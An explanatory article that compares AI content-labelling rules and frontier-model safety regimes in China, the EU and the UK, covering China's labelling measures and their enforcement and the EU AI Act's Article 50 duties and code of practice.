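# Can AI regulation converge across the EU, China and the UK? Labelling and frontier safety rules compared

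## The three approaches and what convergence would mean

AI regulation is the set of laws, technical standards and official practices through which governments control how companies build artificial intelligence and how people use it. China issues separate binding measures for different kinds of service and backs them with technical standards. The EU has one general law, the AI Act. The UK leaves most AI to its existing regulators for medicines, finance, data protection and other fields, and runs a government institute that tests the most capable models by agreement with their makers. Convergence means that rules in different places grow more alike. The term is ambiguous because two sets of rules can come to share their wording and still differ in almost every practical effect.

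### How each government arrived at its approach

China has no single AI law. *Artificial Intelligence in China*, a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, lists ten separate instruments, one of them still a draft. The labelling rules are the oldest strand. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, from the newsletter ocpl (2026), traces them to 2019, when the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead regulator of online content and AI services, and two other bodies ordered prominent labels on inauthentic audio and video made with deep learning or virtual reality. Rules followed on recommendation algorithms, "deep synthesis" (China's term for techniques that generate or alter text, images, sound and video), generative AI services and, in 2025, labelling itself. According to ocpl, the labelling rules were driven throughout by the worry that synthetic material would pass for real and deceive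 the public. They became more precise over time. Officials describe the latest step, which paired the labelling measures with a mandatory technical standard, as a move from rule by principle to rule by technology. The piecemeal approach may not last, since the State Council's legislative plan of May 2026 calls for faster work on comprehensive AI legislation, though it sets no timetable.

The EU chose a single law from the start. Its legislative process began in April 2021, and Fudan University researchers point out that generative AI took off during the negotiations. Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, contrasts the EU's choice of binding rules with the ethics guidelines and recommendations that most regulators were then producing. The European Commission presents the AI Act as a way to let Europeans trust the technology. The Act's duties rise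 with the risk: it bans nine practices, sets strict obligations for high-risk uses such as sorting job applications, requires disclosure for chatbots and synthetic content, and adds no new duties for spam filters. The Commission's AI Office supervises separate rules for general-purpose models. The Commission also publishes codes of practice, which are voluntary documents that show companies one way to meet a legal duty. It published one on labelling in June 2026 (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). An amending law called the AI Omnibus has since delayed the high-risk obligations to December 2027 and August 2028, but the labelling duties and the rules for general-purpose models already apply.

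British governments have held since 2018 that a blanket AI law would be premature and that sector regulators know their own fields best, according to IAPP's *Global AI Governance Law and Policy* (2024). *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a policy paper from the Conservative government of the day, argued that regulators should look at how AI is used, because a chatbot that summarises an article and one that gives medical advice may run on the same technology but carry very different risks. The paper gave regulators five principles to apply, without legal force at first, and warned that early legislation would burden businesses. In November 2023 the same government hosted the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park, and set up what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI).

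Labour came to power in 2024 with a manifesto promise of binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. The government's legislative programme of May 2026 still contained no such bill (Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). Ministers still want existing regulators to deal with most AI where people use it, a position the AI minister restated in a written answer in February (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports a more limited step, an amendment of 19 October 2026 to a cyber security bill, meant to help the government learn how AI-related security incidents happen.

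The main steps fall in this order. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) takes account of the Omnibus for the later European dates.

| Date | Where | Instrument or event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 (in force 1 January 2020) | China | Provisions on online audio and video services | ocpl |
| April 2021 | EU | Legislative process for the AI Act begins | Fudan University |
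| 1 March 2022 | China | Provisions on recommendation algorithms in force | DLA Piper |
| 10 January 2023 | China | Deep synthesis provisions in force | DLA Piper |
| 29 March 2023 | UK | White paper on AI regulation | UK government |
| 15 August 2023 | China | Interim measures on generative AI services in force | DLA Piper |
| November 2023 | UK | Bletchley summit | IAPP |
| 1 August 2024 | EU | AI Act enters into force | European Commission |
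| July 2025 | EU | Code of practice for general-purpose models | European Commission |
| 2 August 2025 | EU | Duties for general-purpose models apply | European Commission |
| 1 September 2025 | China | Labelling measures and mandatory labelling standard in force | DLA Piper |
| 1 January 2026 | China | Amended Cybersecurity Law, with a clause on AI, in force | DLA Piper |
| 10 June 2026 | EU | Code of practice on marking and labelling | European Commission |
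| 27 July 2026 | EU | AI Omnibus enters into force | Future of Privacy Forum |
| 2 August 2026 | EU | Transparency rules apply; AI Office gains enforcement powers | European Commission |
| 19 October 2026 | UK | AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Telecompaper |
| 2 December 2026 | EU | Marking duty extends to systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 | Future of Privacy Forum |

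### Labelling and frontier safety

This history involves both the labelling of AI-generated content and the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The EU covers both subjects in the AI Act and began enforcing both on the same day, but they have little in common beyond the technology. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), labelling is meant to reduce deception and manipulation. For the most advanced models, the concern is what EU law calls systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, threats to fundamental rights, and AI that escapes human control.

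Labelling a model's pictures does not limit what else the model can do, and a model that passes every test for dangerous abilities can still produce fake photographs with no mark on them. Labelling duties apply to any company with an image app, however small, while frontier safety rules apply to a handful of developers. An inspector can check a file for a mark in seconds, but judging whether a model could help someone attack a power grid requires specialists with access to the model itself, preferably before its release, and their result is an estimate.

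The UK shows that a country can test frontier models without requiring labels on AI-generated content. AISI tests frontier models before release, but RPC's *UK government publishes research briefing into labelling of GenAI content* (2026) found no British legal requirement to label AI-generated content. So if China and the EU agreed on a common mark for synthetic images, that would be no reason to expect them to share the results of tests for cyberattack skills.

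### Labels, marks, metadata and watermarks

Suppose someone uses a phone app to generate a picture of the local high street under a metre of water and sends it to the neighbours. The app may print "AI-generated" in a corner. This is a visible label, a sign that people can see or hear, which China calls an explicit label. The app may also add a machine-readable mark, a signal that software can detect whether or not the neighbours notice it. China's version is the implicit label.

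A machine-readable mark can be metadata or a watermark. Metadata is information about a file's origin that is stored with the file but separate from what the viewer sees, much as a phone camera stores the time and location of a photograph. A watermark is a signal embedded in the image, sound or text itself, and it may be hidden or visible. Taking a screenshot creates a new file without the original metadata. A hidden watermark may well survive because it is in the pixels, though ocpl notes that strong compression or a deliberate attack can ruin it too. Even a modest image generator, well short of a frontier model, can produce images in large numbers.

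Lawyers and officials do not always distinguish watermarks from metadata. Bond and Ren (2025), in *New AI Content Labelling Rules in China*, give as an example of an invisible watermark one "applied to the metadata of an image file". According to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), the Commission's guidelines list watermarks and metadata as separate techniques. China's labelling measures also separate them. They require companies to put an implicit label in the metadata but only encourage them to add a watermark, according to the translation in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025).

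### Five things that can converge

Rules can converge in their aims, legal duties, technical specifications, enforcement or results. Convergence in one of these does not necessarily lead to convergence in the others.

Agreement is easiest to find on aims. The EU's lawmakers justified machine-readable marks by citing misinformation, fraud, impersonation and consumer deception (AI Act, *Recital 133*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). China's regulators also want to stop synthetic content from fooling people. But governments that share an aim can impose quite different legal duties. China gives platforms and app stores their own labelling duties. Bond and Ren point out that the AI Act places none directly on either, and instead puts its labelling duties on the company that supplies an AI system (the provider) and on whoever uses it professionally (the deployer).

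Two governments that impose identical duties might still require different technical specifications, such as the size of a label or the fields in the metadata. For frontier models, they might require different tests or disagree about which scores are alarming. Enforcement covers who checks, how often, and what happens to a company that fails. Results are the rules' effects on the public, such as the share of synthetic videos that reach viewers with a label, or the number of serious incidents that a safety rule prevents. Detailed rules do not guarantee results. China's are the most detailed of the three, but in June 2026, nine months after they took effect, the ocpl study still found plainly AI-generated videos without labels on major Chinese platforms.

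Knill (2005) distinguishes convergence from policy transfer, in which one government uses knowledge of another's policies to make its own. Transfer is a process that may or may not make the policies more similar. British officials, for example, could study the EU's labelling code and then write something different. Convergence has to be observed over time, because two rules that resemble each other today may always have done so, or may have been closer five years ago. It can also be towards stricter or weaker rules, so the three governments would have converged if they had all dropped their safety duties.

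### Same rule, accepted rule, compatible rule

The UK, France and China use different wall sockets. Under harmonisation, all three would adopt the same socket and the same safety rule for whatever is plugged into it. Under mutual recognition, the safety rules would stay different, but each country would let its shops sell a charger that had passed another country's test, because it considered that test good enough. Interoperability requires less from governments because the rules and sockets stay as they are. The manufacturer builds one charger that takes every voltage, passes every test and comes with a choice of cords.

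Under harmonisation, China and the EU would have the same AI labelling rule. Under mutual recognition, Chinese and EU regulators would each accept files labelled to the other's requirements. With interoperability, a single file could carry the labels both sides require, or a single test report on a frontier model could satisfy several authorities. Mutual recognition depends on trusting another country's inspectors as well as its rules, which is a lot to ask of rivals. Engineers can sometimes achieve interoperability even when the governments have little contact.

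The AI Act harmonises regulation within the EU by giving its 27 member states one set of rules for a single market, as EEAS's *Safer and more transparent AI* explains. The British government set a more modest aim in its 2023 white paper, promising to work for interoperability with other countries' regimes.

Anyone who says that the three systems are converging should therefore specify which of the five things has moved, and whether the outcome is a common rule, an accepted one or merely a compatible one. Each piece of evidence has to be judged against both questions. The Bletchley Declaration, which China, the EU, the UK and the US all signed in 2023, is evidence about aims but almost none about enforcement. A shared metadata format would be good evidence on specifications, but it would not show whether anyone checks the files.

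### Why it matters in practice

AI models and the things people make with them routinely cross borders, but legal duties differ between jurisdictions. A developer that offers a frontier model in Britain may let AISI examine it before release. The minister's statement of October 2026 (Narayan, 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*) describes weeks of talks with the companies and the US government to keep that access, and lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon among the models being tested. In the EU, the AI Office can demand technical documentation for the same kind of model, evaluate it and fine the provider. In China, a company may have to pass a security assessment and file with the authorities before it offers a generative AI service to the public. One product can therefore be subject to three sets of duties, and small companies have fewer lawyers to handle them. Bond and Ren expect differences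 between labelling rules to add significant complexity for companies that offer AI tools in several countries and for advertisers who run one campaign across them.

ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, already varies its labels by market. On Dreamina, its image and video service in China, free users get a visible watermark that paying users can avoid, ocpl reports. Seedance 2.0, aimed at customers abroad, has no visible watermark by default. People in China can still reach Seedance through a virtual private network, which disguises their location, so videos made outside the Chinese rules can end up on Chinese platforms.

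## China's labelling rules and their first year

China's labelling duties began in 2019 with a single article on audio and video. As ocpl, the newsletter of the Oxford China Policy Lab, points out, it called for a "prominent" label without defining the word in technical terms. From March 2022, the provisions on recommendation algorithms required platforms to label any unlabelled synthetic material they came across before passing it on. The deep synthesis provisions, issued later that year, extended labelling to text, images and virtual scenes. Companies had to add a visible label where content might confuse the public, and a machine-readable mark in every case.

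In March 2025 the CAC, the ministries for industry and public security, and the broadcasting regulator issued the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content (the Labelling Measures). The mandatory standard GB 45438-2025 was published with them, and both took effect on 1 September 2025. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* explains that standards with the prefix GB have almost the force of law, while those marked GB/T are recommendations. For a company's compliance staff, the standard can matter more than the law because it specifies how large the label text must be.

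The Labelling Measures have only 14 articles, which Geopolitechs' *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* reproduces in full. They add detail to the older rules without replacing them. They set no penalties of their own, since Article 13 leaves violations to the authorities' powers under existing law.

The government cites traceability and cost, as well as deception, in explaining the rules. In an interview, a CAC official said that labels would show which content is synthetic, who made it and where it came from. The official said the Measures do not require hidden watermarks in media files or hidden marks in plain text because these are still technically difficult or could raise companies' costs. Geopolitechs lists some of the incidents behind the rules, including fake recordings of Lei Jun, the head of the phone maker Xiaomi, which drew over 120 million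 views around the October 2024 holiday. *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, describes a milder case in which a guesthouse owner in Lanzhou posted an AI-generated clip of his "new Maybach" in August 2025 and old friends rang to ask for loans.

### From the app to the feed

Suppose the flooded high street from the earlier example is in Chengdu and the picture comes from a Chinese app. The app's provider must first decide whether the picture needs a visible label, which depends on whether it might confuse or mislead the public. A fake flood plainly meets this test, although ocpl notes that the rules do not clearly define it. An annex to the standard lists typical services where confusion can arise: chatbots and writing tools, synthetic voices, altered faces, immersive scenes, generators of images, music and video, and anything else that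 generates or significantly alters information. The annex is not binding and keeps confusion as the test, but a cautious company will take it as a reason to label nearly everything.

The standard, *网络安全技术 人工智能生成合成内容标识方法* (国家市场监督管理总局 [State Administration for Market Regulation], 2025), sets the form of the label. Most written and spoken labels must contain "AI" or its Chinese equivalent, and a word for "generated" or "synthesised". The other requirements depend on the medium.

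| Content | Form of the visible label | Position | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Words, or a small corner mark with "AI" | Start, end or a suitable point in the middle | Clear type and colour |
| Image | Words | Edge or corner | Letters 5% as high as the shortest side |
| Audio | Spoken words, or a rhythm of short-long, short-short | Start, end or a suitable point in the middle | Normal speaking speed, or a clear rhythm |
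| Video | Words | Edge or corner of the opening frames; optional later | Letters 5% as high as the shortest side, for 2 seconds |
| Virtual scene | Words | Edge or corner of the opening view; optional later | Letters 5% as high as the shortest side |
| Chat window or similar | Words on continuous display | Near the content, or at the top, bottom or background of the screen | Clear type and colour |

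On a picture 1,080 pixels wide and 1,920 high, the label's letters must be at least 54 pixels tall. The rhythm used to label audio is Morse code for "AI". A two-second label at the start of a ten-minute film satisfies the video rule. Anyone who skips the opening sees no label in the picture itself, although the Labelling Measures also call for one around the player. Regulators have since gone further for micro-dramas, which are very short serials watched on phones. 香港中通社's *中國9月起施行新規* (2026), a Hong Kong news agency report, describes a rule in force since 1 September 2026 that requires a label in a conspicuous place in every AI-made episode.

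Providers must include the machine-readable mark whether or not the picture could confuse anyone. The file's metadata must contain a field whose name includes "AIGC" (AI-generated content). The standard prescribes seven entries for this field.

| Entry | What it records |
|---|---|
| Label | 1 for AI-generated, 2 for possibly AI-generated, 3 for suspected |
| ContentProducer | Name or code of the provider that generated the content |
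| ProduceID | The provider's unique number for the item |
| ReservedCode1 | Optional security information from the provider |
| ContentPropagator | Name or code of the platform that distributes the content |
| PropagateID | The platform's unique number for the item |
| ReservedCode2 | Optional security information from the platform |

A file may hold only one such record. The provider initially fills in the platform's fields with its own details as well. The reserved fields can hold a digital signature, which would help to expose tampering, but the standard does not require one. Signatures are central to C2PA, the industry specification for recording where a file came from. The standard also does not specify how much handling the mark must survive. Xiong writes in *The Label Mandate* that embedded marks must withstand compression and conversion, but the standard contains no such clause.

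TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, adopted a further guide for engineers on 28 August 2025, just before the deadline. It explains how to write the record into JPEG, PNG and other image files, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Image Content*. This precision helps interoperability because a foreign developer can write the Chinese field into its files without any agreement between governments.

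The Chengdu app also had to pass an app store's checks. Under Article 7 of the Labelling Measures, the store must ask developers whether their app generates content with AI and, if so, check their documents on labelling. The store learns little from these documents about the files the app will produce six months later. Some stores have added their own checks. A CAC statement on the Phoenix news site (凤凰网, *中央网信办专项行动*, 2026) credits Huawei's store with a dedicated review of labels and of the registration that AI services need.

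When the user posts the flood picture, the platform must classify it. If the platform finds the metadata record, it treats the picture as confirmed and tells viewers that it is AI-generated. If the record is missing but the user declares the picture AI-generated, the platform tells viewers only that it may be. If there is no record or declaration but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI, it tells viewers that the picture is suspected of being AI-generated. The platform must then add the result, with its own name and number, to the metadata. An undeclared picture receives no notice if its record is missing and the platform's software doesn't detect that it is AI-generated.

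Article 10 requires users themselves to declare AI-generated content when they post it, and the platform must give them a way to do so and remind them. The same article forbids anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide labels, or to supply tools for doing so.

### Article 9 and the missing visible label

Article 9 lets a provider supply content without a visible label if a user asks for it, as an illustrator might for a finished picture. The user agreement must first set out the user's labelling duties and responsibility for the content. The provider must keep logs, including who received the content, for at least six months, and the metadata record stays in the file. Responsibility for the visible label passes to the user, who, according to the CAC's explanation, must still declare the content and add the label before publishing it.

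Providers keep logs in case the customer does not label the content. If an unlabelled flood picture causes a panic, the number in its metadata identifies the provider, and the provider's log identifies the person who asked for it. This works only while the number and the log both still exist. Article 9 lets the provider delete the log after six months, although a picture can circulate for years.

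Companies have found commercial uses for the Article 9 exemption. ByteDance's Dreamina, for example, charges users for output without a watermark. Dramart, a ByteDance service for short AI videos, instead gives users who want this a clear explanation of the legal requirements first. The Labelling Measures neither require nor forbid a charge. According to ocpl, the extent to which providers profit from the exemption is speculative.

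### What the enforcement figures count

The Chinese campaign totals count what officials and platforms removed, so a higher total can mean more violations, more inspectors or a broader definition of a violation. Measuring compliance would require knowing how much AI-generated material people upload and what share of it carries a label, and the totals include neither figure.

The CAC works largely through campaigns called Qinglang, or "clean and bright". One of them removed 960,000 items in about two months, which ocpl compares with more than 130 million video uploads a day across the Chinese internet. The comparison gives a sense of scale, though most of those videos may have had nothing to do with AI. MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025) places the removals between April and June 2025, before the Labelling Measures applied, so the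 figure is evidence of how much the CAC could remove but not of compliance with the Measures. The campaign also targeted face-swapping and voice-cloning.

In February 2026, regulators announced action specifically against unlabelled AI content. TechNode (2026) reports that they penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items, but the violations included invented stories and the impersonation of public figures, which would have been illegal even with a label. More than 98,000 accounts had been removed over unlabelled AI content by early May, according to the OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026). That entry is marked as AI-generated, so the number deserves some caution.

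The totals from the next campaign are much larger but less informative about labels. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) announced four months of action against AI disinformation, harm to minors and "digital swill", the official term for low-grade AI content. In the first phase the authorities cleared more than 6 million items and acted against 14,000 AI products, 凤凰网 reports. Missing labels were one target, along with unregistered models, weak content filters and the deliberate corruption of training data. In the second phase the authorities cleared another 5.61 million items and acted against 49,000 accounts. The seven kinds of case described in the CAC's statement, in Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), include faked disaster scenes and violent cartoons aimed at children, but not missing labels.

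A separate drive on short videos does count labels, but not only AI labels. *中央网信办从严处置一批短视频内容标注不规范的账号和平台* (赵, 2026) reports that in about two months platforms corrected or added labels 1.275 million times and removed 241,000 videos. The total does not show how many of those videos involved AI. The published cases involve actors in invented scenes, such as a quarrel between a bride and her mother-in-law, or a delivery rider with a long-lost daughter. The drive shows that platforms can fix labels in bulk when the CAC presses them.

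Cases against named companies are better evidence, because they link a specific penalty to a specific breach. On 28 April 2026 the CAC announced that local authorities had summoned the operators of three ByteDance products for failing to label AI-generated content effectively. The products were the video editor Jianying (known abroad as CapCut), the character-chat app Catbox, and Dreamina (Jiang, 2026, *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*). The authorities ordered corrections, issued warnings and penalised the staff responsible. Jiang mentions no fine. The case shows that one of China's largest technology companies was not fully complying eight months after the rules took effect, and that the CAC was willing to criticise it publicly.

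A smaller company in Sichuan fared worse. Its mini-program, a small app that runs inside WeChat, offered chat and image generation. *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026) lists three failures: no visible labels, no metadata record, and no visible labels on exported files. The CAC, which published the case in September, ordered the program offline. The firm had also skipped a compulsory security assessment, so the labelling failures alone may not have led to the program's removal. The case shows that inspectors looked inside files as well as at the screen. A handful of published cases cannot show how many other apps would pass the same inspection.

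Rednote, the lifestyle platform also known as Xiaohongshu, reported handling over one million cases of AI-related misconduct between January and April 2026. According to ocpl, more than 800,000 of these were accounts run by AI, which post and chat as if they were people, and nearly 150,000 were fake posts generated with AI. Rednote would still have the AI-run accounts, which make up most of the total, even if every post were correctly labelled. It handled roughly 1,250 fake posts a day, while users post over 9 million times daily. That could be most of the fakes or a small fraction of them, depending on how many the platform missed.

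### Missed videos and wrongly flagged artists

Manual checks provide some evidence of what platforms miss. In February 2026, a researcher from the newsletter ChinaTalk found many unlabelled AI videos on Rednote. In June, ocpl found unlabelled videos on Rednote and WeChat's video channels, although another campaign had already begun. These checks show that violations were easy to find on large platforms, but they don't measure how common violations were. They probably also miss the best fakes, since a person browsing notices only the videos that look artificial.

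Platforms also label human work as AI-generated. Users of Rednote and Weibo complain that the platforms flag text they wrote themselves, particularly when it follows a popular template. Digital artists see the notice "may contain AI" on their own drawings, and some now livestream their work to prove that a human made it. It is impossible to tell from complaints how common the mistake is, but if Rednote's software wrongly flagged 1% of human posts, it could mislabel up to 90,000 a day.

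Both errors have the same technical cause. Platforms can identify AI-generated material most easily by reading a file's metadata record, but the file can lose that record before it reaches them. Some sellers also offer services that remove labels, although Article 10 prohibits this. Once the labels are gone, platforms have to rely on human reviewers and on detectors, which are programs trained to recognise AI-generated material.

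ocpl reports that commercial detectors scored 91% on fully AI-made images but only 55% on real images that AI had partly altered. The lower score is close to chance if half the test images were unedited, or means that the detectors missed nearly half the edits if every image had been altered. The flood picture would fall into this harder category if someone made it by adding water to a genuine photograph of the high street. The tests covered commercial products, so the systems that Rednote and Douyin (TikTok's Chinese sister app) run may do better or worse. Detectors can also lose up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on images from a model they have not met before, so a platform that tested its software last year cannot assume that it still works.

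GB 45438-2025 specifies the height of the letters on a label but sets no minimum for how much unlabelled material a platform must detect. The regulator has issued guidance on detection, but ocpl describes it as vague and not binding. Without a required detection rate, an official who finds unlabelled videos on a platform has no agreed way to decide whether the platform broke the rules or the available technology could not detect the videos.

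### Business interests and foreign videos

ocpl concludes that the labelling people actually encounter depends less on the Labelling Measures than on each platform's business interests. Dramart and Dreamina are good evidence for this on the providers' side. The same company owns both and the same law applies to both, so the law cannot explain why one educates its users about unmarked output and the other sells it.

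ocpl's main example among platforms is Rednote, which goes well beyond what the state requires in policing AI. It has its own reasons to do so, because it attracts users with the promise of contact with real people, and automated accounts undermine that promise. Platforms that earn money from any kind of traffic may be more tolerant, though ocpl infers this from their incentives and does not compare results. Both spot checks found unlabelled videos on Rednote, which suggests that a platform can want to enforce the rules and still lack the means.

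According to ocpl, the regulators tolerate a good deal of imperfect compliance, within limits, and run recurring campaigns to remind companies that they are being watched. That fits the record of 2026, with its long quiet periods and sudden large totals. It also limits what convergence through shared rules could achieve. Another government could adopt GB 45438-2025 word for word and get different results, because its platforms would have different reasons to comply and its officials might not run campaigns.

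Material from abroad is even harder for China to control. The Labelling Measures cover companies that fall under the earlier provisions, and the deep synthesis provisions apply to services offered within China (国家互联网信息办公室, *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定*, 2022), so ByteDance can set a different default for Seedance 2.0 abroad. If a Seedance video reaches a Chinese platform without an AIGC record, the platform has to rely on the uploader's honesty or its own detectors. ocpl expects that closing this gap would take international coordination on provenance standards, the common formats for recording where content comes from, because no country can police every tool whose output its citizens see.

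## The EU's marking and labelling rules

In China, app stores, AI companies, platforms and users all have labelling duties, but Article 50 of the EU's AI Act binds only providers and deployers, not platforms that just distribute other people's content. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explicitly exclude a private person who posts a deepfake on social media from the Act. Anyone who regularly earns money from such posts counts as a professional, so the Act would cover many influencers.

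The duties also apply to companies outside the EU. A Californian or Chinese company must comply if it offers its system on the EU market, and an advertiser anywhere must label a deepfake it directs at European viewers. Open-source systems have no exemption. Article 50 also requires deployers of emotion-recognition and biometric-categorisation systems to inform the people exposed to them, but that has little to do with synthetic content.

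### Telling people they are talking to an AI

Article 50(1) applies to providers of systems meant to interact directly with people. They must design these systems so that people learn, by the start of the exchange, that they are dealing with an AI. The duty covers chatbots, telephone assistants and robot pets. It also covers AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as booking a hotel. Agents must also disclose whom they are acting for. The duty does not cover spam filters or translation tools, because people do not converse with them.

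The European Commission expects a single prominent notice to be enough in most cases. It thinks reminders will probably be needed where people could grow attached to the system or come to harm by misunderstanding it, as with AI companions and health advice. Mentioning it in the terms and conditions or calling the chatbot an "assistant" does not count as notice.

Providers can skip the notice if it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person that they are dealing with AI. The Commission limits this exception to cases where almost no doubt remains. A looser reading could have exempted most chatbots, since most people now know that they exist. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, but a help-desk chatbot open to the public does not. The police may also use an undercover AI agent without the notice where the law authorises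 it, but a chatbot that takes crime reports from the public must still carry one.

### Marking synthetic content

Article 50(2) requires providers to put a machine-readable mark in the audio, images, video and text that their systems generate or manipulate. Like China's metadata record, the mark is required even if the content couldn't fool anyone, so a cartoon dragon needs one just as fake footage of a flood does. Providers must also give people a way to detect the mark.

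The marks and detectors must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, taking into account cost and the state of the art. How much this limits the obligation is uncertain. The European Commission treats feasibility as objective, so a small company cannot use a lack of engineers as an excuse.

No mark is needed where the AI only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter the user's input. The Commission's fairly generous examples include correcting grammar, translating a text, removing red-eye, blurring faces and colouring a black-and-white film. A summary of an article does need a mark, as does a photograph whose meaning changes because AI has removed a person from it. Systems that the law authorises for criminal investigations are also exempt.

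The guidelines also exclude source code, outputs of a few words, messages between machines, and some technical material that stays inside a company. These exclusions are not in the text of Article 50(2). The Commission infers them from the rule's purpose, which is to help people tell synthetic content from other content, and a court could disagree.

### Deepfakes and the lighter rule for art

Under Article 50(4), deployers must disclose deepfakes, whatever their intentions. The Act defines deepfakes as AI-generated or manipulated images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission takes "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, so an invented but realistic person counts.

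A shop that used the picture of the flooded high street to advertise flood barriers would almost certainly have to label it. A resident who made the picture to amuse the neighbours would not have to label it, although the app's provider would still have to mark the file. The provider's mark would not count as the shop's label, because viewers can't see it.

Obvious fantasy does not count as a deepfake. The Commission's examples include a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower and mice arguing about cheese in an advertisement. Advertisers may also show a real car against an AI-generated background without a label, as long as the result does not mislead people about the car. But an AI-generated product picture that makes the goods look better than they are must be labelled.

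Deployers must still disclose deepfakes in evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works, but they may do so in a way that does not spoil the work, such as in a film's credits or on a gallery's entrance ticket. If a piece informs as well as entertains, the ordinary disclosure rule applies. The Commission does not accept realistic AI-generated Holocaust scenes on social media as artistic or fictional work. Deployers need not disclose deepfakes that the law authorises for criminal investigations.

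### Text on matters of public interest

Deployers must also label AI-generated or manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission interprets this requirement broadly. Its examples include a lifestyle website's article on diets and disease, a listed company's report to investors, and a storm warning from a weather service. The requirement does not cover fantasy novels, most advertising copy, or a news summary that a chatbot gives to a single user.

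The duty does not apply if someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing the text and either a person has reviewed it or an editor has exercised control over it. The reviewer must know the subject and check at least the facts, not just the spelling. Any substantive AI rewriting after the editor has signed off cancels the exemption. A further exemption, for criminal investigations, would allow the police to publish an AI-generated terrorism alert without review or a label if the law authorises it.

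A newspaper can therefore publish AI-written articles without labels if its editors check them properly, but a website that posts the same articles automatically must label them. European readers cannot assume that a person wrote an unlabelled article.

### Two layers of marking

Article 50 leaves the choice of marking technique open. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* of 10 June 2026 (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) offers companies one way to comply. According to the European Commission, six independent experts drafted it with input from more than 180 stakeholders. The Code is based on the position that no single technique can currently meet all four of the Act's requirements for most content. Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) identifies this as a key development since the first draft.

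Companies that sign the Code must use at least two layers of marking for images, audio, video and text in formats such as PDF. The first layer is metadata recording that the content is AI-generated or manipulated, with a digital signature and, where possible, a time stamp. The signature lets software check who issued the record and whether anyone has changed it. The second layer is a hidden watermark, which serves as a backup if the metadata is lost. The Code only encourages companies to put the provider's name in the metadata, whereas China's standard GB 45438-2025 requires the name and makes the signature optional.

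Plain text in a chat window or on a web page cannot carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark. Text shorter than 200 tokens, or about 150 English words, needs no watermark because current methods often fail on text that short. Car navigation systems and similar closed products may also use a single layer of marking if their output cannot leave the device.

Signatories must try to preserve metadata marks in the files that users feed into their systems. They must prohibit users from deliberately removing marks, although open-source developers need only advise against it. They may not sell or promote tools for removing marks.

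### Detection tools and quality criteria

A signatory must provide a way to detect every type of mark it uses. This can be a public specification, software or an online service. If the public may see the content, the public must normally have access to the detector. The main exception is for watermarks in plain text, where a signatory may restrict access to verified experts, such as journalists and researchers, because the results are less reliable. Signatories must delete uploaded content as soon as the check is over.

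A person with a suspicious picture may not know which company's system produced it, and trying every detector would be tedious. Bontcheva and colleagues give signatories until 2 February 2027 to deal with this problem for watermarks. Signatories can adopt a common method for querying each other's detectors, add a "signpost" (a second mark that anyone can read and that identifies the right detector), build a shared detector, or find a comparable solution. Metadata standards already exist, so signatories had to use an established one from the start.

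The Code turns the Act's four requirements into criteria for the marks and detectors together.

| Criterion | What the company must achieve | How it shows this | Numerical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | People can reach the detection result and understand it | Assessment with users | None |
| Reliability | The detector correctly identifies unaltered content | Error rates on varied samples | None; rates must be "low" |
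| Robustness | Detection still works after compression, cropping, screenshots, printing and scanning, or deliberate attack | The same error rates, measured after changes to the content | None |
| Interoperability | People can check content whichever company's system made it | Established standards for metadata; a shared solution for watermarks | None, only the February 2027 deadline |

The missing thresholds matter most for reliability. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of genuine pictures, a newspaper that checks 10,000 genuine photographs from readers will wrongly suspect 100 of them. The Code does not settle whether 1% is low. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies test their own systems against internal benchmarks and industry practice, and the authorities may review the results. Two companies could both report low error rates after tests of very different difficulty. The experts had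 some reason not to set a fixed threshold, which might soon be out of date or suit only some kinds of content. But without one, an inspector will find it hard to prove that a company's detector is too weak.

### The EU icon

The second part of the Code, which is for deployers, offers a free icon based on the capital letters "AI". One version is for fully AI-generated content, another is for content that AI has modified, and a third is a basic version to which deployers can add their own information. Bontcheva and colleagues report that, in user tests in several member states, icons with an explanatory word such as "modified" were significantly more noticeable and clearer than those without one.

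Signatories can use their own equivalent label if "AI" is its main visual element. The Code sets no minimum size, but viewers must be able to notice the label without clicking. In a video, the label must appear at the start, after any interruption such as an advertising break, and at regular intervals where possible. An audio-only recording should normally open with a short spoken disclaimer in plain language.

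### What signing brings, and who has signed

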